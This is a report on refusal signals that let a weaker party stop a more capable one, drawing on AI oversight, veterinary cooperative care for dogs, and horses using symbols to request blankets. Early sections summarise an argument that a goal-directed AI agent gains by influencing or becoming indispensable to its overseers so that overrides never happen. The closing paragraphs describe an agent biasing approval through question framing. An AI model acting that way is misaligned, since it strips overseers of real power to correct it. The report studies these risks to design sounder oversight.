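# Refusal signals that weaker principals can use against a more capable agent

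## What a refusal signal is and why a weaker party needs one

A refusal signal is an agreed action that one party uses to stop another from starting or continuing something. For example, a dental patient raises a hand and the dentist lifts the drill, or a dog steps off a mat and the vet takes her hands away. In both cases, the one who signals knows less about the procedure than the one performing it, and may be unable to say what is wrong with it.

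People are now in a similar position with AI agents, software that acts by itself, for example by running code, moving money or sending messages. The person in charge often cannot tell whether an agent's plan is good, and this gets harder as agents become more capable. She may still be able to say no. The problem is how to make her refusal work when she cannot judge the plan.

In this report, an agent is the party that acts, and a principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts and who claims the right to stop it. The terms come from economics, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that principal-agent theory applies to AI only imperfectly, because economists developed it for utility-maximising agents bound by contracts. This report uses the terms without those assumptions. A human principal who supervises an AI agent is an overseer. The weaker party in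 any pairing is the one who knows less or can do less and who holds the signal, whether animal, child, patient or overseer. Weakness in this sense doesn't depend on rank, so an overseer may own the company and still be the weaker party.

### Why refusing takes less knowledge than evaluating

Suppose an AI agent proposes to reorganise a company's customer database overnight. To evaluate the plan, the overseer has to predict its effects, compare it with the alternatives and spot whatever the agent left out. She can refuse it knowing only that something is about to happen, that she does not want it to happen, and which button to press. Refusing well is harder. An overseer who turns down plans at random will lose good ones along with bad, and a refusal signal cannot improve her judgement. It does give her time to ask somebody else or wait.

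Some proposals try to restore the missing understanding instead. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes that an AI must ask for approval before consequential actions, such as a large transaction or firing someone, and that the approval counts only if the human understands the reasons, drawbacks and benefits. The AI might first have to teach them the background and even quiz them. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that reviewers who cannot assess every change to a program assess the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, because those are short, stable and far fewer. Both proposals still require the human to understand something. When they don't, or when there is no time to teach them, refusal is the option they have left.

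Two papers argue that a weaker party needs a refusal signal even when the agent is well behaved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable, since any system flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Clark's argument in *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies even to an agent with a benevolent goal. If an agent holds its goal as settled, the possibility that people will override it and revoke that goal lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. The agent therefore benefits from anything that makes an override less likely, almost whatever the goal is. A goal of protecting human welfare rules out killing the people who hold the override, but not influencing them or becoming indispensable to them, since these need not harm anyone. The end point is "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable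 in force".

Clark's argument is conceptual, and he restricts it to agents that don't think human intervention could correct their mistakes. People disagree about how common such agents are, and an agent unsure of its own objective may prefer to defer. But the argument explains why a stop button alone does little to guarantee that people can stop an agent.

### Consent, assent, dissent and veto

In medical ethics, consent is informed agreement given before a procedure begins by someone able to understand it. Spriggs (2023), in *Children and bioethics*, lists the usual elements: the person is competent, receives a thorough disclosure, understands it and acts voluntarily. By that standard, an overseer who approves a plan she cannot understand has not given informed consent to it.

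Assent is affirmative and continuing agreement by someone who cannot give full consent. For assent, *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* requires at least a minimal understanding of some aspects of a study and the ability to communicate a choice, and a surrogate must still consent on the person's behalf. Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, distinguishes assent from acquiescence, which is cooperation without objection and requires no understanding of what will happen.

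Dissent is the least demanding of these notions. It is any expressed objection, whether or not the one who objects can give reasons. A child's dissent, Spriggs writes, "requires a lesser level of understanding, if any", and Johnson extends the idea to animals, which can object to pain or distress as it occurs. *Child's objection to non-beneficial research* contrasts a distress-based account of a valid objection with a capacity-based one, under which researchers must respect a child's dissent only if the child is also capable of assenting. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, implies the capacity-based account if read literally. A veto on those terms would be of little use to an overseer, because she would lose it just when she could no longer understand the agent's plans.

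Dissent can be overridden. Johnson gives the example of a child who objects to research that offers a treatment unavailable elsewhere. A parent may override the objection on the ground that the parent understands what is at stake. A veto is the power to prevent an action whatever others think of one's reasons. The difference matters especially for AI, because a very capable agent could always claim to understand the stakes better than its overseer. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that an agent has no right to make a choice for the engineers, even if it foresees the results more accurately than they do. On this view, human authority should keep its boundary as capability grows and become easier to exercise. The paper rightly labels this an opinion, but without a similar principle the overseer can only object.

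A refusal signal is how the weaker party exercises a veto. The parties agree on it in advance (an animal learns it through training) because spontaneous dissent is easy to misread. Johnson points out that a frightened prey animal may freeze, whereas a predator becomes more aggressive. A research subject who pulls away may just be tired or hungry.

### Start signals and stop signals

A bookkeeper uses an AI agent to pay suppliers. At noon the agent has forty invoices ready and can pay one a minute. There are two simple ways to give her some control over these payments.

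With a start signal, the agent pays nothing until the principal presses "begin", whereas with a stop signal it starts paying at noon and continues until she presses "stop". Suppose she is in a meeting until one o'clock with her phone off. When she comes out, the agent will have made no payments under the start signal and all forty under the stop signal, because her inaction meant "no" in the first case and "carry on" in the second.

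With a start signal, the bookkeeper refuses by not sending it, so she doesn't need to notice anything, find a button or have a working phone. But somebody may hurry her, mislead her or wear her down until she presses "begin" without meaning much by it. A stop signal fails when she would object but doesn't send it, or sends it too late. If she gets out of the meeting after a dozen payments, she can stop the other twenty-eight, but the first dozen are gone. Johnson describes the same limit in drug research, where a participant may begin to object only because of a drug already in the body.

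*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this contrast as a gate versus a switch. At a gate, the process cannot produce its result without the human's contribution. With a switch, the process runs by default and the human can intervene to prevent or change the result. Baum and Laux place the dividing line between two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. They argue that this step changes the kind of causal role the human has, although the scale presents it as one more increase in machine authority. On their account, a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes.

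*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) plays down the difference. It models a weapon system that classifies objects as targets. In one version the system engages only if the operator authorises it, and in the other it engages unless the operator aborts. The operator has to decide either way, so in this model the only real difference is whether carrying out a given decision requires her to act. That seems right for an alert operator with time to think. But the model assumes that the operator has made a decision, which the bookkeeper in her meeting hasn't done. The choice between the two signals matters most for weaker parties, meaning people who are absent, overloaded or confused.

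Even if start signals are safer for an inattentive overseer, they cannot be used everywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action, people cannot approve each step. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and users choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Most real arrangements will therefore mix gates and switches. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). The same car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand and has no refusal signal for the braking itself.

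### What silence can count as

Silence may express agreement, but it can also let an action go ahead when the person has not agreed. Under the stop signal, the bookkeeper's silence let the payments run, which does not prove that she agreed to them. In the US federal regulations on research with children, eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* defines assent as affirmative agreement and does not count a mere failure to object.

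Adults do sometimes agree by keeping quiet. The notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retell an example that Simmons, a political philosopher, published in 1976. A company chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, with attendance mandatory, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have tacitly consented, provided that

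- they know that the situation calls for their consent;
- they have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it;
- they know when that period ends;
- objecting is reasonably easy;
- objecting does not cost them something extremely bad.

He imagines, as a breach, a board on which a member must lop off an arm to object.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, adds a member who was daydreaming when the chairman spoke. Simmons thinks it absurd that anyone could give binding consent unintentionally. Edward disagrees, arguing that the daydreamer could have listened and is responsible for not doing so, so the chairman may be right to hold him to the new date. Even on Edward's looser view, an overseer who could not have kept up with her agent does not consent by staying quiet.

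Baum and Laux argue that an overseer who watches closely and decides not to step in certifies the result, since she would have prevented a defective one. But an agent that receives no signal may be unable to tell whether the overseer is watching or absent.

### The overseer in the animal's place

Animal trainers have worked on a version of this problem for years. In cooperative care, an animal learns to take part in its own medical handling and can leave if it chooses. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* (Novack, Schnell-Peskin and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice back to students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Trainers teach the animal a "start button" behaviour, such as placing both front paws on a target, to signal the handler to begin, and a "stop button" behaviour to signal the handler to end the procedure. A dog can use these signals without understanding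 what the procedure is for.

With AI, the overseer is in the animal's position and the AI agent is in the trainer's. The agent knows the procedure and carries it out, while the overseer has a simple signal and a poor view of what is happening.

Writers who compare AI to animals usually put AI in the animal's place and humans in the handler's. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers and doctors should at first treat opaque autonomous systems much as they would dogs, and see themselves as handlers responsible for what happens. *War Elephants* (2024) likewise calls for specialist operators to understand and direct military AI as handlers once did elephants. The closest published match for the reverse comparison, with humans in the animal's place, comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Fortune (2025) reported that he called a mother and her baby the only model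 we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and urged developers to give AI something like maternal care. A baby's cry resembles a refusal signal, but Hinton's proposal relies on the mother's instincts rather than on an agreement about what the cry means.

Nobody appears to have published a version that puts the overseer in the animal's place. The analogy is untested and has obvious weaknesses. For example, people build the agents they oversee, whereas animals don't build their trainers.

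### Five questions for any refusal signal

The same five questions apply whether the weaker party is a dog, a dental patient or an engineer.

1. Can the weaker party send the signal? She has to know that it exists, and it has to be within her reach at the moment she needs it. A raised hand is no use to a patient whose arms are strapped down.

2. Does the stronger party notice it? An agreed signal is easier to recognise than a flinch, but somebody still has to be looking, or a machine has to be checking for it.

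3. Does the stronger party obey it? An AI agent may stop because it leaves the decision to a human who can stop it, which is deference. Or machinery outside the agent may halt it whatever the agent decides, which is an enforced stop. Good results with one are not evidence for the other.

4. What does refusing cost? Novack and colleagues hold that genuine choice needs at least two available alternatives, so a dog that can get its dinner only by cooperating has not freely cooperated. An overseer pays in other ways, for instance with a missed deadline or an awkward conversation with her manager.

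5. What does silence count as? Part of the answer is mechanical: either the action waits or it goes ahead. The rest depends on whether the silent party knew that she could object and had a fair chance to do it.

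## Dogs that start and stop their own veterinary handling

Cooperative care came to pet dogs from zoos and aquariums, where a vet has few ways to take blood from a bear without sedating it. *The Future of Husbandry Behaviors in a Zoological Setting* dates trained blood sampling in marine mammals to the 1980s and trained urine sampling to the 1990s. Böhm (2020), in *Effect of cooperative care training on dogs' behaviour during a veterinary examination*, lists other examples, including a snow leopard that had pregnancy scans without anaesthesia and grizzly bears that voluntarily took part in blood sampling. In one study she cites, rhesus macaques learned to put an arm into a sleeve to show they were ready for the needle. In this kind of training, the procedure ends if the animal breaks off the posture.

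Ken Ramirez influenced many of the dog trainers who took up the method. He spent nearly 26 years at Chicago's Shedd Aquarium, according to Fenzi Dog Sports Academy's *The Eye of the Trainer*. Novack and colleagues recount his work with a beluga whale that had stopped doing the harder things her trainers asked for, such as presenting her tail for a blood draw. Ramirez suspected that she had lost trust in the younger trainers. He let her touch a target for a reward at any point in a session, even if a trainer had just asked for something else, which gave her an easy way to say no. Her refusals fell from 38% to 2%. The case involves only one whale, with no comparison animal, and Novack and colleagues don't say whether touching the target counted as a refusal. If it didn't, the rate may have fallen partly because some refusals were no longer counted.

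Chirag Patel, a London dog trainer, devised the Bucket Game, which Whole Dog Journal's *Cooperative Care for Dogs* explains step by step. The handler rewards the dog for looking at a small bucket of treats until it can keep looking for at least ten seconds. Then she moves a hand towards the dog's side without touching it. If the dog keeps its eyes on the bucket, she stops her hand and gives the dog a treat. If the dog looks away, she draws her hand back, waits for the dog to look at the bucket again, and moves her hand more slowly and a shorter distance the next time. Eventually she touches the dog's coat, and later she holds a brush as well. On the first few tries the dog may look away only out of curiosity, but the handler still withdraws her hand so the dog learns that looking away makes her stop.

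Eva Bertilsson and Emelie Johnson Vegh developed several other ways to use start and stop buttons with pets. CattleDog Publishing describes a common start button called the chin rest. The dog places its chin in the handler's hand when it is ready and lifts its chin when it needs a break.

### Teaching a dog to stand on a mat

In 2019, Böhm taught dog owners in Vienna a complete protocol of this kind. The dog signalled by standing with both front paws on a mat. The training went roughly as follows.

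1. The owner says a marker word and gives the dog food a second or two later, until the dog looks for food when it hears the word.

2. She lures the dog's front paws onto the mat and feeds it several treats there, then lures it off again with only one. She repeats this until the dog steps onto the mat whenever it sees it. She then lengthens the stay to at least five seconds and moves the mat to new places.

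3. Handling begins once the dog is on the mat. The owner shows the dog her empty hands, strokes towards the part of the body she is going to touch, touches it briefly and gives a treat.

4. If the dog steps off, she takes her hands away and the treats stop. She starts again only when it returns to the mat, and with something easier.

5. She makes the handling longer or firmer in small steps, mixing in easier repetitions so that it doesn't simply get worse and worse.

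6. A stranger goes through the same steps, and the dog practises on a table.

The steps can be very small. To prepare a dog for a rectal thermometer, the handler first strokes its back and tail, then lifts the tail for one second and works up to ten. She touches the dog's thighs with a cotton swab and gradually moves closer to the anus. She then swaps the swab for a thermometer, held sideways at first so that it can't go in. She adds lubricant, inserts the thermometer for one second, and works up to ten. She leaves the thermometer off until the last step because it beeps.

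The mat combines a start signal with a stop signal. The dog has to keep agreeing by staying on the mat, much as a person has to keep hold of the handle of a lawnmower that cuts out when released. The handling ends if the dog leaves for any reason, even if it has only wandered off or lost interest. Trainers still have to check what a signal means to the animal that gives it. A dog that steps off also stops getting treats, and some critics argue that food makes the choice unfree.

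A held posture is a less reliable signal when the dog is frightened. Riemer, Heritier and colleagues (2021), in *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats*, point out that severely threatened dogs may freeze and stop giving other signals. A frozen dog stays on the mat, so its posture looks like agreement. Böhm therefore taught owners to watch for lip licking, turning the head away and leaning backwards, and to stop when they saw these signs even if the dog hadn't moved its paws.

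She also suggests that a dog may be quicker to signal with a chin rest than with a mat, because lifting its chin takes only a tiny movement, while stepping off a mat takes almost as much effort as pulling away. She chose the mat partly because it suited every step of the examination.

### When nobody can honour a refusal

According to Whole Dog Journal, the main rule of the Bucket Game is that the handler must honour every request to stop. The owner shouldn't use the game with a groomer or vet who won't stop when the dog looks away, or for a procedure that nobody can interrupt once it has started.

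The signal means something to the dog only because of what follows it. If a dog steps off the mat and the handling continues, it learns that stepping off doesn't work. It still wants the handling to stop, and its remaining options are to struggle, growl or bite. Behaviour analysts call it extinction when a behaviour dies out because it no longer produces its usual result. Böhm also cites research reviews that conclude that losing control over something unpleasant is more stressful than never having had control. In an experiment that she and Novack and colleagues both cite, people who lost control over a painful stimulus tried harder to avoid it. If dogs react the same way, a stop signal that sometimes fails could leave a dog worse off than no signal at all.

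Some procedures, such as treating a bleeding wound, have to go ahead even if the dog refuses, so trainers prepare dogs for them separately. Trainer Deborah Jones's list of ten basic skills, reprinted in Whole Dog Journal, starts with the chin rest or Bucket Game and has separate entries for restraint and for wearing a muzzle. Benoit, in *Getting Consent at the Vet*, asks owners to give the clinic a written list of the dog's trained behaviours and the stop behaviour for each. She also recommends an emergency plan that records which restraint the dog tolerates best, from whom, and which sedatives suit it. Riemer and colleagues advise vets to consider stopping a non-urgent procedure if the animal is severely distressed, and to prepare it for a new appointment with medication or training. They prefer sedation to a traumatic experience.

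A reader of the Whole Dog Journal article objected that puppies handled only with their agreement may grow into dogs that bite during ordinary handling. The reader's evidence was one adolescent dog, which is not enough to show that cooperative care was the cause. Still, a dog that has never practised being held is poorly prepared for an emergency, which is a good reason to teach restraint as well.

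In practice, the dog has a say over how and when people treat it, but much less over whether they do. The handler decides beforehand which procedures the dog can refuse, and if it refuses one it needs, the vet can still sedate it.

### The Vienna trial

Wess, Böhm and Schützinger tested the mat protocol in a blinded, controlled trial, published as *Effect of cooperative care training on physiological parameters and compliance in dogs* (2022). Three theses cover parts of the trial in more detail: Böhm's, Wess's (2021, under the same title) and Schützinger's *Cooperative care training as a means to prepare dogs (Canis lupus familiaris)* (2022). All four publications describe the same dogs and the same two examinations, so they count as one trial.

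The researchers enrolled 47 dogs and examined each of them once. They assigned 26 to training and 21 to a control group. Seven dropped out for their owners' private reasons, which left 22 trained dogs and 18 controls. The assignment was only partly random. They balanced the groups for age, sex, training experience and fear of the vet, but also considered what the owners wanted. Because the training took place in classes, they put dogs that were afraid of or aggressive towards other dogs in the control group.

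Owners in the training group attended 8 to 12 one-hour classes and practised at home. Owners in the control group received written instructions for two exercises unrelated to an examination, which according to Schützinger were lying on one side and resting the chin in the owner's hand. The chin rest is an odd choice for a control exercise because trainers often use it as a start button, but these owners didn't link it to any handling.

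The second examination took place about 140 days after the first. Two veterinary students, Wess as the vet and Schützinger as his assistant, carried out both without knowing which dogs had trained. Every dog stood on a table with a bathmat at the front end. Wess listened to its heart and lungs, looked at its ears, eyes and teeth, felt its belly and pulse, and finally took its rectal temperature. The assistant kept one hand on the dog's chest and the other under its belly. The owner stood nearby and offered treats at fixed points. If the dog repeatedly struggled or tried to escape during the same step, the team ended the examination.

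Wess, the vet, was blinded to which dogs had trained. He would soon have worked it out if he had responded when a dog stepped off the mat, so he ignored the signal. If a trained dog stepped off, its owner was supposed to ask him to stop.

The table compares how the two groups changed between the visits. The figures come from Wess and Böhm.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | No significant difference between the groups' changes (p = 0.60) |
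| Heart rate variability, three measures | No significant difference (p = 0.51 to 0.63) |
| Ear position, tail position, wagging, avoidance, freezing, lip licking | No significant difference on any of the six |
| Temperature difference between the ears | Significant difference (p = 0.038, or 0.008 without one outlying dog) |
| Examinations ended early, trained dogs | 5 of 22 at the first visit, 12 of 22 at the second |
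| Examinations ended early, control dogs | 4 of 18 at the first visit, 2 of 18 at the second |

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and low values tend to go with poor coping. In both groups, heart rate was higher and variability lower on the table than in the waiting room, so the examination seems to have been the most stressful part of the visit. But Wess had usable recordings from the examination for only 16 trained dogs and 17 controls, so a small benefit of training could easily have gone undetected.

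The ear temperatures are the only result in the table that might favour the training. Wess treats a right ear that is warmer than the left as a possible sign of stress. In the control group, the typical dog showed no difference at the first visit, but about three quarters of the dogs had a warmer right ear at the second. In the training group, about three quarters already had one at the first visit, before the training began, and this changed little. Crediting the training therefore means assuming that the trained dogs would otherwise have got worse too, but they may have had less room to get worse because most already had a warmer right ear.

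### What happened to the signal

Wess and colleagues counted a dog as compliant if it completed the examination. They had expected training to raise compliance, but compliance fell. Examinations ended early for 12 trained dogs, 11 of them at the thermometer, and four of those 11 hadn't finished thermometer training.

Böhm reviewed the videos to see what the trained dogs did with the mat. Five stayed on it throughout without struggling. Ten either stepped off or did not get on at the start. Only two of those ten dogs' owners asked for a pause, and the other eight said nothing. The remaining seven dogs struggled or tried to get away without stepping off first.

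The signal worked as intended for one dog. The dog stepped off the mat, its owner asked the vet to stop, and after the pause the dog went back and stayed there for the rest of the examination.

Novack and colleagues argue that the trial unintentionally extinguished the stop signal in 21 of the 22 dogs. That number is too high, because Böhm counted five dogs that never tried to leave the mat. Novack and colleagues also say the dogs hadn't practised with unfamiliar people, but Böhm's protocol included strangers, usually the other owners in the class. They are right, though, that the dogs hadn't practised in the clinic or while an assistant held them. Wess thinks the restraint may have been a major reason the training didn't carry over.

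Böhm's figures don't support ignored signals as the main reason examinations ended early. Four of the eight dogs whose owners ignored the signal had their examinations ended early, compared with seven of the twelve that never gave it separately from struggling. These figures give no sign that the ignored dogs did worse, but the numbers are too small to rule out an effect. Some dogs may have learned to struggle because stepping off did nothing, whereas struggling got them off the table.

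Compliance is also a questionable measure of success for this kind of training. A dog that has learned it may refuse should sometimes refuse, and counting completed examinations cannot distinguish that dog from one that has become more frightened. The trial does show that the trained dogs did not become easier to examine under these conditions.

The owners' silence is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing a refusal signal. The researchers had told them they could ask for a break at any time, and the classes had taught them to do so when the dog stepped off. Böhm suggests that they may have been reluctant to instruct a vet, too nervous themselves, or convinced that the dog just had to get through it. For the signal to work, the owner had to notice it, agree with it and speak up to someone with more authority. Böhm recommends involving vets in the training, or teaching them to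 recognise the signal so that it doesn't depend on the owner.

The training looked much more successful in class. Fifteen of the 22 dogs reached every training goal, and the other seven reached all but the thermometer. Böhm, who ran the classes and so knew which dogs had trained, rated 19 dogs as good or very good at letting an unfamiliar person examine them. The six dogs she thought had improved most had all been difficult to handle at the start, and all six had their second examination ended early.

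Wess found that the heart rates of dogs with higher ratings for improvement fell more between the visits. Novack and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign. But this was one of eight correlations he calculated on 15 dogs, and it only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The dogs with higher ratings also had lower heart rate variability at the second visit, which suggests they were coping worse.

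### Does the choice itself lower stress?

Benoit writes that animals have a smaller physiological stress response when they know what to expect and have choices. She lists the Vienna trial among her three references, but its comparison of heart rates doesn't support this claim. The trial also couldn't have tested the claim properly, because the training group got treats, gradual exposure, a warning before each touch and owners who were learning to read body language, as well as a way to stop. If the trained dogs had been calmer, any of these could have been the reason.

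Other research on preparing dogs for the vet has the same difficulty. Novack and colleagues describe an earlier study in which owners spent four weeks getting fearful dogs used to touch, with written and video instructions. The dogs showed slightly less fear afterwards, but their heart rates didn't change, and many owners hadn't followed the programme. Squair (2023) found less fear in a study of 28 dogs after changing how veterinary staff handled them, but this study also changed several things at once.

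Novack and colleagues cite indirect evidence from people, including research in which a sense of control over a source of stress reduced bodily arousal. In another experiment, 21 people learned to choose between a cue for mild pain and a cue for severe pain. When the experimenters secretly gave them severe pain after they chose the mild cue, participants rated it as less painful than when they had chosen the severe cue. Novack and colleagues suggest that something similar may help animals through occasional painful handling. But participants who chose the mild cue expected mild pain, and that expectation alone could explain the lower ratings. They also could not stop the pain once it began, which the mat is supposed to allow.

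A direct test would be to train pairs of dogs with the same treats and the same gradual exposure. One dog in each pair could pause the handling by stepping off the mat. Its partner's handling would pause at the same times, regardless of what the partner did. If the dogs that controlled the pauses were calmer, that control would be the likely reason.

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this for veterinary handling. Faunalytics' *Can I Touch You?* summarises a pilot study that gave therapy dogs a choice about being touched, but those dogs were meeting people who wanted to stroke them, not vets. A Swedish project, SLU's *Better compliance and health with low stress handling of dogs*, began in January 2024 and runs until 2032. Its stated goal is to develop training guides and tools for owners and clinic staff, which may again mean testing a whole package.

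## Horses that ask for a blanket by touching a symbol

To check whether a dog that steps off its mat is objecting, a handler needs other evidence of what the dog wants. A Norwegian team got such evidence for horses by asking them whether they wanted to wear a blanket, because in some weather the answer is obvious. A horse sweating under a thick blanket presumably wants it off, and a bare horse standing tense in cold rain presumably wants one on.

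In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) taught 23 horses to answer by touching a board. A horizontal bar meant "put the blanket on" (a start signal), a vertical bar meant "take the blanket off" (a stop signal), and a blank board meant "no change".

### Ten steps in two weeks

Professional trainers worked with each horse for 10 to 15 minutes a day. Nadeau (2022) describes the ten steps in detail in *Equine Management*. In the first four, the horse learned to walk up to a board and touch it firmly with its muzzle. The trainer called a short "Ya!" at the right moment instead of using a clicker, which was too hard to use in winter gloves, and gave the horse thin slices of carrot. After eight good touches in a row, the trainer introduced the two bars one at a time. If a horse in a blanket touched the vertical bar, the trainer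 gave it carrot and took the blanket off straight away.

In the sixth step the horse saw both bars together, and only the relevant one earned a carrot, so a horse already wearing a blanket got no carrot for asking for one. The trainers soon began to vary the positions of the boards, a necessary precaution because horses may favor one side. *A systematic review on the effect of individual characteristics and management practices* describes a counting test in which most horses chose the left side on more than two thirds of trials, regardless of which side had the larger quantity.

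The seventh step was a heat test and, on a separate day, a cold test. For the heat test, the researchers kept a thick blanket on the horse until it was hot, and checked that it touched "blanket off". For the cold test, they left it outdoors without a blanket in rain or chilly weather until it tensed up or tucked in its tail, and checked that it touched "blanket on". In the eighth step, the horse had to finish with 12 correct choices in a row. A horse guessing between two boards would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting any given run of 12 right.

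A horse could have passed the steps so far without asking for anything. The right answer had always been a change, so the horse only had to learn to touch the vertical bar for a carrot when it had a blanket on and the horizontal bar when it didn't. That rule works in both heat and cold. The ninth step introduced the blank board, which earned a carrot but left the blanket as it was. The horse then chose between the blank board and whichever change was possible, and repeated the heat and cold tests, where the right answer for a horse in a blanket now depended on how warm it was.

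One horse, Blue, shows why the extra tests were needed. Valley News reports that he always touched the symbol that requested a change, apparently because he enjoyed having blankets put on and taken off. He needed several more hot and cold sessions before his choices matched the conditions.

According to Andrews's report on a 2014 conference talk about the project, a horse passed when it made 14 sensible choices in a row under hot or cold conditions set in advance. All 23 horses learned the task within the 14 days Mejdell and colleagues had allowed, and on average they moved on to free choice on day 11.

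### Choices in ordinary weather

In training, the trainers rewarded hot horses for asking to have the blanket off. The horses' success therefore showed that they had learned the answer the trainers wanted, which may or may not have been what the horses wanted. In the free-choice tests, touching either board earned a carrot, so the food no longer favoured one answer.

MRCVSonline's *Horses 'can communicate their preferences with humans'* gives the results for 22 of the horses. On sunny days at 20 to 23 °C, all 10 horses wearing blankets asked to have them removed, and all 12 bare horses chose "no change". At 5 to 9 °C, on a day that EarthSky's *How to ask a horse what it wants* describes as continuously rainy, all 10 horses in blankets kept them and 10 of the 12 bare horses asked for one. The other two chose "no change", but they asked for a blanket in harsher weather, at −12 °C and at 1 °C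 with sleet, so they evidently knew how to ask and probably weren't cold enough on the milder day to want one.

*The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses* (Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2019) reports 355 more tests by the same team, over a wider range of weather. Each horse spent two hours in its paddock, with or without a blanket. A handler then led it to a test area and released it three metres from two boards. After choosing, the horse went back to the paddock for at least an hour, so it experienced the result of its choice.

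Below −10 °C, the horses chose a blanket in 80 to 90% of tests, and above 20 °C they never did. But their choices followed how cold they were likely to feel more closely than they followed the air temperature. On a cloudy, windless day at −1 °C, all four horses tested kept their blankets, while on a sunny, windless day at −5 °C, four of six asked to have them removed. In rain, horses wearing blankets always kept them, but in snow or sleet they kept them in only 59% of tests, the same as in dry weather. Mejdell and colleagues suggest that snow doesn't melt easily on a thick coat, so the skin stays dry.

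A study that did not use symbols had consistent results. Jørgensen found in *The effect of blankets on horse behaviour and preference for shelter* that blankets reduced the impact of bad weather on horses, although the horses still needed a shelter.

A horse's request for a blanket doesn't show that the blanket is good for it. Janne Winther Christensen, a horse behaviour researcher who was not involved in the study, told Science Norway in *Horses can communicate through symbols* that she had expected horses to prefer no blanket at all, because wet and heavy ones cause sores. A horse can signal whether it feels cold without knowing how the blanket will affect its skin over the following days.

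### Why "no change" has its own board

Without the blank board, a contented horse could only have stood still, and the handler couldn't have told whether it was content, hadn't noticed the boards or had forgotten what they meant. With the blank board, a horse touches a board whether or not it wants a change, and gets the same carrot either way. If it touches nothing, the handler knows she doesn't have an answer yet. Nadeau adds that after a "no change" answer the handlers went through a sham blanketing, so a horse like Blue had less to gain by asking for a change.

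A horse's choice of "no change" still doesn't show whether it would rather be bare or blanketed. Mejdell and colleagues estimate that in cloudy, dry and windless weather, a bare horse is equally likely to ask for a blanket or stay bare at −2 °C, while a blanketed horse is equally likely to keep its blanket or ask to have it removed at 6 °C. Between those temperatures, both horses will probably choose to stay as they are. At 2 °C, for example, the statistical model gives the blanketed horse a 66% chance of keeping its blanket and the bare horse a 71% chance of staying without one.

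The researchers think that horses ask for a change only when they are uncomfortably hot or cold. Part of the gap may instead exist because the two groups were mostly different horses, and some were more used to the cold. But if the starting state does affect the answer, whoever sets it can influence the outcome while obeying every signal. An AI agent that began a task and then asked "shall I continue?" might get a yes more often than one that asked "shall I start?"

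The horses also had no board that meant "leave me alone". They could decline a session only by giving up the carrots. Experiments with rats examine this kind of pressure more closely.

### The Clever Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Leading experts on animal behaviour believed his ability was real. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst eventually showed that Hans answered correctly only when the person asking knew the answer.

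In Pfungst's tests, Hans got 90 to 100% of answers right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner didn't. He got 89% right when he could see the questioner, but only 6% when large blinders blocked his view. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, also without realizing it, and he stopped.

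The horses in the blanket study could have picked up similar cues. Their handlers could see which horses were wearing blankets and feel the weather, so on a very hot or cold day they knew which answer to expect. Andrews reports that the trainers did not influence or correct the free choices. But Beran argues that an experimenter who knows the right answer and watches the animal respond can't rule out having given a cue, even if they looked straight ahead. Letting the horse loose only partly solves this problem. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* points out that handlers of search dogs can still give cues when the dog is off the leash, for instance by lingering where they expect it to find something.

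The abstract of the 2016 paper mentions no safeguard against cueing, and neither does the test procedure in the 2019 paper, which refers readers to the earlier paper for details. It is therefore unclear whether the team ruled out cueing.

The results give some reason to doubt that cues from the handlers explain everything. Mejdell and colleagues had predicted that most horses would want a blanket at low temperatures, yet most of those tested on the sunny day at −5 °C wanted theirs off. Individual horses also differed widely. Among horses tested without blankets, one asked for a blanket in 87.5% of its tests and another in only 22.2%. Accidental cues could have produced these differences only if the handlers expected different choices from different horses. That is possible, since they knew the horses and had noticed some of them sweating in the sun.

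Beran recommends dividing the work so that whoever sees the animal's response doesn't know what it should be. For the blanket test, the handler could be someone who has never learned what the symbols mean, so she would know it was cold but not which board a cold horse ought to touch. *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance* (2026) used a weaker safeguard in a different learning test. An experienced trainer watched the other experimenters' posture and gaze for unintended cues, but only for the first 6 of 16 horses.

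Cueing is especially harmful to a refusal signal because it biases errors towards what the stronger party expects. In a study of scent dogs that Beran describes, handlers who wrongly believed that a place contained the target scent reported more alerts there. Either the dogs responded to the handlers or the handlers saw what they expected to see, and in both cases the reported alerts reflected the handlers' own beliefs. An AI agent could similarly bias an overseer's answer by wording its question so that approval seems the natural response.

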